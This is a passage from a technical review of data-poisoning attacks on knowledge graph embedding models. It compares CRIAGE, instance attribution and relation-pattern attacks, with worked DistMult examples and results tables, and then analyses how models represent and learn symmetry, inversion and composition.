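In the DistMult example, **z** is Karl times affiliated_with, or (2, −2). Suppose the attacker adds (Account17, owns, Joe), for which **z'** is (−2, 3). This false fact scores 0, so φ is 0.5. If H is the identity matrix, the formula changes Joe's embedding from (3, 2) to about (2.76, 2.35), and the target's score falls from 2 to about 0.8. If Joe appeared in many more facts and H were ten times as large, the same addition would lower the score only to about 1.6.

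H has one row and one column for each entry of a single vector, so it stays small even when the graph is large. For deletions, CRIAGE applies the formula to every training fact that shares the target's object. For additions, it first treats **z'** as a free vector and uses the gradient to find the value that would change the target's score most. A second neural network, the inverter, converts this vector back into a subject and a relation.

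The inverter recovered both correctly for 89.5% to 98.0% of test pairs, depending on the model and graph. However, those tests used the vectors of real pairs, and the optimised vector is not guaranteed to be close to any of these. Bhardwaj considers the network too simple to generate good graph facts, and many of its suggestions are absurd. For example, to attack the fact that Princess Henriette had a child named Violante Bavaria, CRIAGE proposed adding that Al Jazira Club plays for Violante Bavaria.

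Pezeshkpour and colleagues checked the estimates against retraining on two tiny graphs, Nations (14 entities) and Kinship (104). For each of ten random targets, they removed the neighbouring facts one at a time, retraining the model each time. They also tried 200 random additions per target. The table gives the rank correlation between the candidates' estimated and true influence, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

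| Estimate | Nations, additions | Nations, deletions | Kinship, additions | Kinship, deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate's own score | 0.03 | −0.01 | −0.09 | 0.01 |
| Influence function without the Hessian | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRIAGE | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Influence function | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

An influence function is a similar estimate that allows every vector in the model to move. CRIAGE, which moves only one vector, was nearly as accurate in this test. The candidate's own score was useless for estimating influence, because a fact that the model scores highly may have no effect on the target. But the vectors in this test had only ten entries, because the full influence function ran out of memory with longer ones.

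The experiments on larger graphs tested only additions, with one false fact per target. CRIAGE-Add searches for the addition that most lowers the target's score. CRIAGE-Best compares that addition with one designed to raise the score of the strongest false competitor, and uses whichever is expected to cause the larger change. The table shows the loss in Hits@1, in percentage points, for all test facts and for the 100 with the narrowest lead over their strongest false competitor.

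| Model and graph | All test facts: random | Add | Best | Narrow lead: random | Add | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistMult, WN18 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 15.2 | 9.6 | 18.8 | 27.3 |
| ConvE, WN18 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 14.2 | 10.3 | 12.4 | 21.6 |
| DistMult, YAGO3-10 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 10.1 | 12.4 | 42.0 | 50.7 |
| ConvE, YAGO3-10 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 9.3 | 17.0 | 38.5 | 45.2 |

CRIAGE-Best beat random additions in every test. CRIAGE-Add also beat them, but less convincingly, and by only about two points against ConvE on WN18. Random additions hurt ConvE more than DistMult, but chosen additions hurt it less. This could mean that ConvE is harder to attack, or that CRIAGE's estimates are less accurate for it.

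### Comparing training facts with the target

Bhardwaj, Kelleher and colleagues (2021) tried much simpler estimates in *Adversarial Attacks on Knowledge Graph Embeddings via Instance Attribution Methods*. They compared three families of instance attribution methods, which trace a prediction back to the training examples behind it.

Instance similarity is based on the assumption that a model's prediction depends on training facts similar to the predicted fact. Each scoring function's last step reduces a list of numbers to a single score, so skipping that step gives a vector for each fact. In DistMult, the vector for (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) is (6, −4), whose entries add up to the score of 2. The attacker deletes the nearby training fact whose vector is most similar to the target's, measured by dot product, distance or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors.

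Gradient similarity compares the loss gradients of a training fact and the target fact, which describe how training on each would change the model's parameters. If both would change the parameters in the same direction, the training fact probably helped the prediction.

Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, add a correction for how firmly the rest of the data holds each parameter:

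influence of x on the target ≈ g(target)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(x).

Here g is the gradient of the loss for a fact, and H is the Hessian for all the model's parameters. The DistMult model for WN18RR has about 8 million parameters, so H would have about 66 trillion entries. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore used an algorithm called LiSSA, which approximates H⁻¹g(target) from samples of the training data. They also added a damping term to H, because H is guaranteed to have an inverse only if the loss curves upwards in every direction.

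The targets were 100 test facts that the clean model ranked first, except for TransE on WN18RR, which ranked only 15 facts first. Each method could make one edit per target, to a fact sharing at least one of its entities, and Bhardwaj and colleagues re-ran both older attacks under the same rule. All clean models start with an MRR of 1.00 on their targets. After deletions, the MRR was:

| Deletion chosen by | DistMult, WN18RR | ComplEx, WN18RR | ConvE, WN18RR | TransE, WN18RR | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ComplEx, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 | TransE, FB15k-237 |
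|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, anywhere | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Chance, near target | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| CRIAGE | 0.73 | – | failed | – | 0.62 | – | failed | – |
| Instance similarity (cosine) | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
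| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Influence function | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

On WN18RR, deleting one fact per target, chosen by cosine similarity, cut DistMult's Hits@1 on those targets from 1.00 to 0.16. This instance similarity measure took about 0.07 seconds for all 100 DistMult targets, compared with 9 seconds for gradient similarity and 4,752 seconds for the influence function. Deletions chosen by dot product only lowered Hits@1 to 0.89, probably because the dot product gives higher scores to facts with long vectors, whether or not they are relevant.

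Instance similarity, the method that needs the least computation, may work so well on DistMult because of how DistMult combines vectors. Multiplication doesn't depend on order, so (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) has the same vector, (6, −4), as (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe). If the training set contains the target with subject and object swapped, no other fact can be more similar. Such swapped facts are common in WN18RR, where they reveal the answer to roughly a third of test queries, and DistMult ranks 38% of the test facts first. The attack probably deletes the swapped fact in many cases. ConvE gives the two directions different vectors, which would also explain why instance similarity fails on ConvE while gradient similarity succeeds.

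The attacks on FB15k-237 look weaker when compared with random deletions. Deleting one random fact per target from anywhere in the graph lowered DistMult's MRR from 1.00 to 0.68. These 100 deletions are 0.04% of the training facts and can hardly have done so much harm. Most of the fall must come from retraining itself, as we would expect for targets chosen by their rank in the clean run. The best attack on DistMult therefore lowered its MRR from about 0.68 to 0.56, a reduction of 18% rather than the 44% that Bhardwaj and colleagues report. On WN18RR, random deletions left DistMult at 0.97, so the attack caused nearly all of the damage there.

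The success of gradient similarity also seems to conflict with the Nations experiment, where the influence function failed without the Hessian. This may be because an entity in Nations appears in more than 200 facts on average and the test required ranking all the candidates correctly, whereas an attacker on WN18RR only has to pick the best of a few. The damped, sampled Hessian that Bhardwaj and colleagues used may also correct the gradients less well than the exact Hessian did in Nations.

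### Turning an influential fact into a false one

To choose a fact to add using these comparisons, an attacker would have to score millions of candidates. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead take the most influential training fact and replace one of its entities to make the new fact. For (Karl, owns, Account42), they replace Account42 with the entity whose vector is least similar to it. Training must then fit Karl + owns to two very different objects, which should weaken the true fact's contribution to the target. The attacker only has to compare Account42 with the other entities, about 40,000 in WN18RR.

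With one such addition per target, the MRR was:

| Addition chosen by | DistMult, WN18RR | ComplEx, WN18RR | ConvE, WN18RR | TransE, WN18RR | DistMult, FB15k-237 | ComplEx, FB15k-237 | ConvE, FB15k-237 | TransE, FB15k-237 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance, anywhere | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Chance, near target | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
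| Zhang and colleagues | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| CRIAGE | 0.98 | – | failed | – | 0.66 | – | failed | – |
| Instance similarity (cosine) | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Influence function | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

These additions are far weaker than the deletions they come from. On WN18RR, they lowered the MRR of DistMult, ComplEx and ConvE by around 0.1, and on FB15k-237 they lowered MRR by at most about 0.05 more than random additions did. Adding a contradictory fact evidently doesn't cancel the original, which is still in the graph.

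For TransE on WN18RR, random additions near the target did slightly more damage than any chosen ones. Bhardwaj and colleagues suggest this is because most of these targets and their influential facts share hierarchical relations such as has_part. Deleting a has_part fact breaks a link in the hierarchy, but adding a false one leaves the hierarchy in place for TransE to use. With only 15 targets (30 queries), the difference could also be chance.

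### Where the estimates fail

CRIAGE and influence functions both assume that training has reached a minimum of the loss and that retraining would end at a nearby one. But the loss of an embedding model has many minima, and the poisoned model is trained from scratch, so it may reach a distant one. Méroué and colleagues found that an entity's nearest neighbours in the vector space vary greatly between runs with different seeds. An estimate based on the clean model's vectors may therefore be wrong for the retrained model, even if it is accurate for the clean one.

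CRIAGE can also fail to produce an estimate, because it has to invert a Hessian matrix. Pezeshkpour and colleagues write that this matrix is invertible in practice, but when Bhardwaj and colleagues ran the published code on their ConvE models, it stopped with an error because the matrix had no inverse. Damping avoids this error by changing the matrix, which also changes the estimate.

CRIAGE's main formula leaves out the movement of other vectors, which may matter more on real graphs than it did on Nations and Kinship. The swapped fact (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) contains both of the target's entities, so deleting it moves both of their vectors, but the formula accounts for only one of them. The original form of CRIAGE excludes this deletion because Joe is not the object of the swapped fact. Pezeshkpour and colleagues derive a version for edits that share both the subject and the object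 with the target, in the same positions, but leave testing it to future work.

All of these methods also score each edit as if it were the only one. Suppose that either of two facts would be enough to keep Joe in first place. Deleting one of them changes almost nothing, so both have an influence near zero, and an attacker who ranks facts by influence will pass over them, even though deleting both would change the answer. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect that such group effects are one reason their deletions had less effect on FB15k-237, where each target has many more neighbouring facts. The scores can also overstate the combined effect of several edits, because edits that each look powerful may be redundant.

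CRIAGE did poorly whenever other researchers re-ran it on WN18RR. Bhardwaj and colleagues, in their separate study of relation patterns, found that the facts it added did no more damage than random facts added near the target, leaving DistMult's MRR at 0.87 and ConvE's at 0.90. In the same study, the additions of Zhang and colleagues did slightly more damage, leaving MRR at 0.82 for DistMult and 0.76 for ComplEx.

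One possible explanation is that CRIAGE's formula assumes binary cross-entropy, a loss that treats every fact as a separate yes-or-no question, while Bhardwaj and colleagues trained most of their models with a different loss. They repeated the deletion experiment on WN18RR with a DistMult model trained with binary cross-entropy. CRIAGE's deletions lowered the MRR from 1.00 to 0.67, but those chosen by cosine similarity lowered it to 0.12. The choice of loss therefore explains little of the gap in deletions, though they didn't repeat the test for additions. Testing this model with CRIAGE alone would have overestimated its robustness to losing one fact per target.

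## Relation patterns and three senses in which a model captures one

Deleting (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) can badly damage DistMult's prediction of (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) because DistMult treats every relation as symmetric. Symmetry is a relation pattern, a logical regularity in the form of an if-then rule. Researchers often say a model "captures" such a pattern, but they use the word for three different properties, and a model can have one without the others.

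### The patterns as rules

Bhardwaj and colleagues define the three most studied patterns as rules with variables x, y and z, which stand for any entities. Replacing the variables in a rule with particular entities gives a grounding of that rule.

| Pattern | Rule | Grounding in the bank's graph |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | (x, r, y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl) ⇒ (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) |
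| Inversion | (x, r', y) ⇒ (y, r, x) | (Karl, owns, Account42) ⇒ (Account42, is_owned_by, Karl) |
| Composition | (x, r₁, z) and (z, r₂, y) ⇒ (x, r, y) | (Karl, owns, Account42) and (Account42, is_owned_by, Bob) ⇒ (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) |

A rule's body comes before the arrow and its head comes after. The composition rule here implies that people who share an account are affiliated, which is plausible but not always true. Most rules in real graphs also have exceptions.

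An antisymmetric relation, such as "older than", never holds in both directions between two different entities. In a hierarchy rule, (x, r, y) ⇒ (x, r', y), one relation implies another in the same direction. Transitivity is composition in which all three relations are the same.

### Represented, forced or learned

A model can represent a pattern if some choice of relation vectors makes the rule hold. It is forced to obey the pattern if every choice does. A trained model has learned the pattern if its trained vectors make the rule hold, at least roughly, for the entities in the training graph. Only the scoring function determines what a model can represent or must obey, but what it learns also depends on the data and the training.

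DistMult's scoring function makes every relation symmetric, whatever the training data. It gives (Account42, owns, Karl) and (Karl, owns, Account42) the same score, even if all the ownership facts it was trained on run one way. This does little harm for ownership, because nobody asks what an account owns. It does more harm when the same entities appear on both sides of a relation. If WordNet's training facts include (tabby, hypernym, cat), DistMult also gives a high score to (cat, hypernym, tabby), so tabby competes with feline as the answer to (cat, hypernym, ?).

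ComplEx can represent inversion but can't learn it from a graph without inverse pairs. WN18 contains both hypernym and hyponym, so a model trained on it can learn how they are related. WN18RR keeps hypernym but drops hyponym, so training has no hyponym vector to adjust.

Papers do not always distinguish these properties. *Knowledge Graph Completion by Intermediate Variables Regularization* (2025) proves that a broad class of models related to DistMult is "able to learn" symmetry exactly when a certain matrix has less than full rank. That condition means some nonzero relation vector gives both directions the same score. In this report's terms, the model can represent symmetry, but training may not find such a vector.

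### The algebra of each model

The next table shows which relation vectors make each rule hold for any entities. As before, the bar marks the complex conjugate, which reverses the sign of the imaginary parts.

| Model | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | **r** = 0 | **r'** = −**r** | **r** = **r₁** + **r₂** |
| RotatE | every entry is 1 or −1 | **r'** = **r̄** | **r** = **r₁** ∘ **r₂** |
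| ComplEx | every entry is real | **r'** = **r̄** | no useful solution |
| DistMult | always holds | **r'** = **r** | no useful solution |

In TransE, a fact fits perfectly if **s** + **r** = **o**. For the inverse fact to also fit perfectly, **o** + **r'** must equal **s**, so **r'** = −**r**. The two facts then get the same score even when the fit is imperfect, because **o** − **r** − **s** and **s** + **r** − **o** have the same length.

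For composition, **x** + **r₁** = **z** and **z** + **r₂** = **y** together give **x** + **r₁** + **r₂** = **y**. If the two body facts miss by distances d₁ and d₂, the conclusion misses by at most d₁ + d₂. In TransE, a chain of plausible facts can therefore make its conclusion plausible, with some loss at each step.

Symmetry is harder for TransE. If **s** + **r** = **o** and **o** + **r** = **s**, then 2**r** = 0, so **r** must be zero. Trouillon, Gaussier and colleagues (2017), in *On Inductive Abilities of Latent Factor Models for Relational Learning*, point out that the two directions also score the same if **r** is at right angles to **o** − **s**. With **s** = (0, 0), **o** = (1, 0) and **r** = (0, 1), for example, the error is √2 in both directions. But this error can never be smaller than the length of **r**, and every pair of entities linked by the relation has to meet the right-angle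 condition.

A zero vector also makes every entity a perfect match for itself. The model would rank Karl first as the answer to (Karl, affiliated_with, ?), and Joe could at best tie with him. This may partly explain why TransE ranked the correct answer first for only 3% of Bhardwaj and colleagues' targets on WN18RR, although every correct answer was in its top ten.

The bank's rules lead to the same problem. If is_owned_by is the exact inverse of owns, the two relations' vectors add up to zero, so the rule about shared accounts makes the affiliated_with vector zero. Training would then pull everyone with an affiliation towards a single point.

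RotatE replaces the step with a rotation. Sun and colleagues show that a relation is symmetric exactly when every entry of its vector is 1 or −1, since doing the rotation twice must lead back to the start. An entry of −1 is a half turn, which takes 3 + 2i to −3 − 2i and back, so RotatE can represent a symmetric relation without making the linked entities identical. The inverse relation turns each entry back by the same angle, and composing relations adds their angles. The order of the steps makes no difference in either TransE or RotatE, so if they represent both rules exactly, "mother's father" and "father's mother" get the same vector.

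The condition for ComplEx follows from the fact that a complex number and its conjugate have the same real part. The inverse fact scores

Re(Σᵢ oᵢ r'ᵢ s̄ᵢ) = Re(Σᵢ sᵢ r̄'ᵢ ōᵢ),

which equals the score of (s, r, o) for all entities only if **r'** = **r̄**. Suppose the vectors have one entry each, with Karl = 1 + i, owns = 2 + i and Account42 = 1 + 2i. Then (Karl, owns, Account42) scores 7 and the swapped fact (Account42, owns, Karl) scores 5. If is_owned_by is 2 − i, the conjugate of owns, (Account42, is_owned_by, Karl) scores 7. A relation with only real entries is its own conjugate and therefore symmetric, while one with only imaginary entries gives the two directions opposite scores.

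DistMult is ComplEx without the imaginary parts. It can represent owns and is_owned_by as inverses only by giving them the same vector. ConvE is nonlinear, so none of these equations applies to it, and researchers have to test whether a trained ConvE model follows a pattern.

### A high DistMult score is not an equation

Bhardwaj and colleagues look for a relation's inverse by assuming that a true fact in DistMult, ComplEx or ConvE satisfies **s** ∘ **r** ≈ **o**. From this they derive **r** ∘ **r'** ≈ 1 for inverse relations and **r₁** ∘ **r₂** ≈ **r** for composition. The assumption would be right for RotatE, which measures the distance between **s** ∘ **r** and **o**. But DistMult computes their dot product, which can be large even when the two vectors are far apart.

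In the earlier example, Karl ∘ affiliated_with is (2, −2). An object with this vector would score 8, while one at (10, 0), more than eight units away, would score 20.

The assumption also conflicts with DistMult's symmetry. DistMult gives a fact and its swapped version the same score, so if **s** ∘ **r** = **o** for every true fact, the swapped fact should satisfy **o** ∘ **r** = **s**. Every entry of **r** would then have to be 1 or −1 (except where the entities' entries are zero), but DistMult's scoring function doesn't require this.

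The assumption can therefore lead to the wrong relation. The vector for affiliated_with is (2, −1), so **r** ∘ **r'** = 1 gives (0.5, −1) as its inverse. With that vector, the reverse of (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) scores −2.5, although the original fact scores 2. The correct choice is (2, −1) itself. In ComplEx, multiplying a relation by its true inverse gives each entry's squared length, which is 1 only if the entry has length 1.

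Composition fails for a similar reason. Let all three relations be (1, 1), so that **r₁** ∘ **r₂** = **r** holds exactly, and let **x** = (3, 0), **z** = (1, 1) and **y** = (0, 3). Both body facts score 3, but the conclusion scores 0 because **x** and **y** have no nonzero coordinate in common, although **z** shares one with each.

### Which rules embeddings can express

Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert (2018), in *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?*, give each relation a threshold and accept a fact if its score passes that threshold. A model satisfies a rule if the rule holds for every possible entity vector, including those of entities that might be added later.

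By this standard, DistMult and ComplEx do poorly. A hierarchy rule can hold in them only if one relation is a multiple of the other, or if the model accepts every fact with the implied relation. Suppose the bank wants three relations, owns, manages and audits, to each imply has_access_to. All three must then be multiples of has_access_to, so they differ only in how strict they are, and at least one of them implies another. For example, the model might have to accept that everyone who audits an account also owns it.

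Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert prove a similar result about composition for SimplE, a close relative of DistMult. The rule can hold only if the model either never accepts both body facts together or always accepts the conclusion. DistMult has much the same problem because, for almost any **x** and **y**, some **z** scores highly with both, so the model would have to accept nearly every conclusion.

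Models like TransE fail on different rules. Suppose a wife's spouse is a husband, every wife has a husband, and nobody is both a husband and a wife. If whether two people are married depends only on the difference between their vectors, and if husbands and wives each occupy a convex region (one without dents or holes), all three rules can hold only if there are no husbands or wives.

A model can fail these tests and still be fully expressive, meaning that with enough dimensions it can separate any set of true facts from any set of false ones. ComplEx is fully expressive, but *BoxE* (2020) points out that such a model may memorise its training facts and generalise poorly.

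*Knowledge Base Embeddings* (2024) considers whether a model can represent a chosen set of patterns without also introducing others. TransE can't do this for symmetry, because the zero vector it needs for a symmetric relation also relates every entity to itself. ExpressivE, a later model that represents relations as regions, can do it for the positive patterns, including symmetry, inversion and composition. The result doesn't extend to rules that forbid facts, such as antisymmetry.

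These theorems are stricter than practice requires. A trained DistMult model only has to rank the entities in its graph, and it may follow a composition rule for nearly all of them even though the rule fails for other possible vectors.

### What models learn from artificial data

Trouillon and colleagues directly tested how well models learn relation patterns. They generated relations among 50 entities that were perfectly symmetric, antisymmetric or transitive, or combined these properties, and made about half of all possible facts true. They trained models on 80% of the data and measured how well the models ranked true facts above false ones in a held-out 10%.

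DistMult learned the symmetric relation and failed on the antisymmetric one, as the algebra predicts. TransE did well on symmetry by shrinking the relation vector to zero, which does no harm when the graph has no other relations. It did badly on antisymmetry, even though any nonzero vector makes a relation's two directions differ, probably because a random antisymmetric relation contains loops in which a leads to b, b to c, and c back to a. TransE can fit such a loop exactly only if three copies of the relation vector add up to zero, which no nonzero vector does. A model that can represent a pattern may therefore still be unable to fit a particular relation that follows it.

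Only ComplEx and RESCAL learned both symmetry and antisymmetry, and ComplEx did clearly better. When Trouillon and colleagues trained the models on five relations at once, ComplEx needed 80% of the facts to match a logic program that was given the rules. With 10% of the facts, even the best models were ten percentage points below the best possible result.

A second experiment shows how much a learned pattern can differ from a rule. Trouillon and colleagues generated five unrelated families of 23 people each, with 17 kinship relations. Four of these relations (mother, father, son and daughter) are enough to work out the other 13. The training data included all 17 relations for four of the families, but only mother, father, son and daughter for the fifth. A logic program with the right rules would infer the fifth family's missing relations perfectly. All the models failed, though RESCAL and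 TransE did better than the rest.

This happens because the families share only their relation vectors. Training places the fifth family so that its mother, father, son and daughter facts fit, but many placements that fit these facts still get the grandfather facts wrong. Adding additional complete families doesn't help, because they don't further constrain the people in the fifth.

By contrast, Kim and Kim (2026) argue in *Pattern Over-Generalization of Knowledge Graph Embedding* that models such as TransE and RotatE generalise patterns too readily. If TransE fits one instance of a composition exactly, then **r₁** + **r₂** = **r₃**. This equation contains no entity terms, so the rule applies everywhere in the graph, even if that instance was a coincidence.

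Both arguments can be right, because Kim and Kim's argument depends on an exact fit. In the family data, TransE can't exactly fit the facts about a mother of three without giving all her children the same vector. When the fit is only approximate, so is the equation, and the entities' own facts matter again.

Kim and Kim's measurements also suggest that models generalise patterns only partially. For composition and other patterns with at most ten instances in FB15k-237, they compared the implied conclusions known to be true with the rest. The average error was 15% smaller for those known to be true in TransE, and 13% smaller in RotatE. If the models generalised these patterns perfectly, the two groups would have almost the same error. The difference was 29% in PogRE, which Kim and Kim designed to generalise less from scarce evidence.

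### How common the patterns are in the benchmarks

In 2021, Bhardwaj and colleagues noted that no study had formally measured the patterns in the standard benchmarks. Jin, Yao and colleagues (2023) later measured them in *A Comprehensive Study on Knowledge Graph Embedding over Relational Patterns*, using a program that searches a graph for rules. They filtered the rules by confidence and head coverage. Confidence is the share of a rule's predictions that are in the graph, excluding predictions for which the graph has no answer. Head coverage is the share of a relation's facts that the rule predicts. The table counts the relations that follow each pattern under a strict filter (confidence 0.8, coverage 0.5) and a loose one (0.2 and 0.1).

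| Pattern | FB15k-237, strict | FB15k-237, loose | WN18RR, strict | WN18RR, loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | 26 | 31 | 3 | 3 |
| Inversion | 11 | 67 | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchy or equivalence | 22 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| Composition of two relations | 62 | 185 | 0 | 1 |

These counts contradict some common descriptions. *Joint embedding in Hierarchical distance and semantic representation learning for link prediction* (2023), for example, names composition as a main pattern in WN18RR, but under the strict filter no relation there is a composition of two others. Three relations do follow from chains of three relations, but Jin and colleagues found that each chain consists of the relation itself and two symmetric ones, so these chains add little beyond symmetry. FB15k-237 still has some inverse relations, although its makers tried to remove them.

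Kim and Kim count every combination of three relations that forms a composition at least once, which gives a very different picture.

| Instances of the composition | WN18RR | FB15k-237 | YAGO3-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1,546 | 56 |
| 2 to 10 | 14 | 2,288 | 112 |
| 11 to 100 | 4 | 1,439 | 91 |
| 101 to 1,000 | 0 | 489 | 53 |
| More than 1,000 | 0 | 111 | 6 |

Most of these are probably accidents. One of the rare combinations in FB15k-237 links a film's writer and that person's acting roles to the film's prequel. But frequency is an imperfect guide to whether a pattern is real. In WN18RR, "similar to" is symmetric in meaning but has only 74 instances of symmetry, while YAGO3-10 has 5,742 for "is located in", which isn't symmetric.

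### Accuracy on each pattern

Jin and colleagues also tested whether models do better on the patterns they can represent. They grouped the test facts of FB15k-237 by the patterns their relations follow and measured the MRR of seven models on each group. These are the results for the four models discussed here (the study did not test ConvE). The number after each arrow is the MRR with a correction explained below.

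| Model | Symmetry | Inversion | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.282 → 0.301 | 0.592 → 0.649 | 0.402 → 0.403 |
| RotatE | 0.277 → 0.293 | 0.590 → 0.644 | 0.407 → 0.407 |
| DistMult | 0.264 → 0.264 | 0.603 → 0.622 | 0.338 → 0.338 |
| ComplEx | 0.174 → 0.179 | 0.296 → 0.296 | 0.339 → 0.339 |

Before the correction, TransE leads on symmetry and DistMult on inversion, the patterns that each should handle worst, judging by their algebra. Only the composition results match the theory, with TransE and RotatE well ahead of DistMult and ComplEx. Jin and colleagues conclude that theoretical support for a pattern doesn't guarantee better accuracy on it. ComplEx's results are weak evidence for or against this conclusion, because it did poorly overall in their experiments.

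The grouping probably explains much of this. A test fact counts as symmetric if its relation is symmetric, even if the swapped fact is missing from the training set. In FB15k-237 it nearly always is missing, judging by how badly the inverse-only program of Dettmers and colleagues did there, so a model can't gain much from symmetry. In WN18RR, where the swapped fact is often in the training set, Jin and colleagues found that TransE did considerably worse than the other models on symmetric relations, as the theory predicts.

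Relations also often follow several patterns at once, and some of the groups overlap by up to 50–70%, so a result for one pattern partly reflects the others.

The correction gives a more direct test of what the models learned. Jin and colleagues moved each fact's score towards or away from the score of the rule's body, without retraining. For inversion, they adjusted the score of (s, r, o) by a multiple of the difference between it and the score of (o, r', s). If a model had learned the inversion perfectly, the two scores would be equal and the correction would change nothing.

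DistMult's result on symmetry doesn't change, as we would expect of a model that is forced to obey the pattern. RotatE can represent both symmetry and inversion, but its MRR rises by 0.016 on symmetry and 0.054 on inversion, so it had not fully learned either. An unchanged result is harder to interpret when the model isn't forced to obey the pattern. ComplEx doesn't improve on inversion, but its MRR is only 0.296, so it is more likely that the rule body's score was no better a guide than the score of the triple being predicted than that ComplEx had learned the pattern. For composition, Jin and colleagues suspect that errors add up over the two steps and cancel any benefit.

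Other researchers look at the trained relation vectors themselves. *Block-Diagonal Orthogonal Relation and Matrix Entity for Knowledge Graph Embedding* (2024) introduces OrthogonalE, which represents relations as matrices, and plots how far those matrices are from satisfying each pattern's equation. These distances cluster around zero. Kim and Kim found the same clustering in PairRE, another embedding model, for both common and very rare compositions, so relation vectors that satisfy the equation don't show that the graph contained much evidence for the rule.

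Researchers can control the evidence by planting a pattern in the graph. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (2024) does this for graph neural networks, which compute their predictions from an entity's neighbours. It applies symmetry and hierarchy rules to FB15k-237 and WN18RR, adds the resulting facts, and hides a tenth of the enlarged training set for the model to predict. The same design would suit embedding models, since the experimenter would know which rule each hidden fact follows and whether the facts matching that rule's body are still in the graph.

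## Attacks that work through a relation pattern

An attacker can also stop the model from answering Joe by raising Bob's score, without targeting the fact about Joe. Bhardwaj and colleagues do this in the paper that supplied the bank example. They choose a decoy fact, such as (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob), and add facts from which the model should infer it. If Bob then scores higher than Joe, the model no longer ranks Joe first, even if Joe's score does not fall.

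The added facts are the body of a rule, and the decoy is its head. The three relation patterns give the attacker different facts to add:

| Pattern | Facts added to promote (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) |
|---|---|
| Symmetry | (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl) |
| Inversion | (Bob, has_affiliate, Karl), if the graph has such a relation |
| Composition | (Karl, owns, Account17) and (Account17, is_owned_by, Bob) |

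A second decoy, such as (Bob, affiliated_with, Joe), competes with the target on the query (?, affiliated_with, Joe). The attack therefore adds two facts per target for symmetry or inversion, and four for composition.

The attacker only has to supply one more body of a pattern, because the attack relies on the model extending the pattern to new cases. Kim and Kim criticise this tendency. In FB15k-237, they found patterns with only a few complete instances but a vast number of bodies.

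### One added fact in DistMult

A small example shows how a symmetry attack can work on DistMult. Suppose the embeddings are (1, 0.5) for Karl, (1, 1) for affiliated_with, (2, 1) for Joe and (1.5, 1) for Bob. The target (Karl, affiliated_with, Joe) scores 2.5 and the decoy (Karl, affiliated_with, Bob) scores 2, so Joe ranks first. The attacker adds (Bob, affiliated_with, Karl), which also scores 2 because swapping the two entities doesn't change a DistMult score. A training step that raises the added triple's score therefore raises the decoy's score by the same amount.

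The logistic loss for a true fact is −log σ(score), and its gradient pulls the score upwards with a strength of 1 − σ(2), or about 0.119. A step of size 5 turns this into 0.596. If affiliated_with stays fixed, the step moves two vectors:

- Karl moves by 0.596 × (1.5, 1), to about (1.89, 1.10).
- Bob moves by 0.596 × (1, 0.5), to about (2.10, 1.30).

The target now scores about 4.88 and the decoy about 5.39, so Bob now ranks above Joe even though the target's score has nearly doubled. Measured by the fall in the target's score, this edit has an influence of −2.38, and an attacker who ranked candidate edits that way would discard it.

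The movement of Karl's vector alone would not have been enough, because it raises the target's score to 4.88 but the decoy's only to 3.94. The rest of the decoy's rise comes from the movement of Bob's vector. We therefore expect the attack to work better with decoy entities that appear in few other facts, since fewer facts constrain their vectors.

Real training takes many smaller steps, and the other facts about Karl and Bob counteract them. Training also generates false alternatives to the added fact. Replacing Bob with Joe gives (Joe, affiliated_with, Karl), which DistMult scores exactly like the target. Unless the graph already contains that alternative, training on the added fact also lowers the target's score directly. Inversion and composition attacks usually add facts with other relations, so they lack this side effect.

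### Choosing the relations

A symmetry attack reuses the target's relation. For inversion and composition attacks, Bhardwaj and colleagues search for the relations whose vectors come closest to satisfying **r** ∘ **r'** = 1 or **r₁** ∘ **r₂** = **r**. These equations can select the wrong relation in DistMult and ComplEx, and the search returns a result even when the graph contains no suitable relation.

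In her thesis, Bhardwaj lists the facts behind the largest falls in rank for ComplEx, and some are strange. On FB15k-237, the search composed "appeared in the film" with "has its headquarters in the city" to get a person's gender. To lower the rank of Male as the gender of the singer Bryan Adams, the attack used the decoy fact that his gender is New York City. It added that Adams appeared in the film St. John's University and that St. John's University has its headquarters in New York City.

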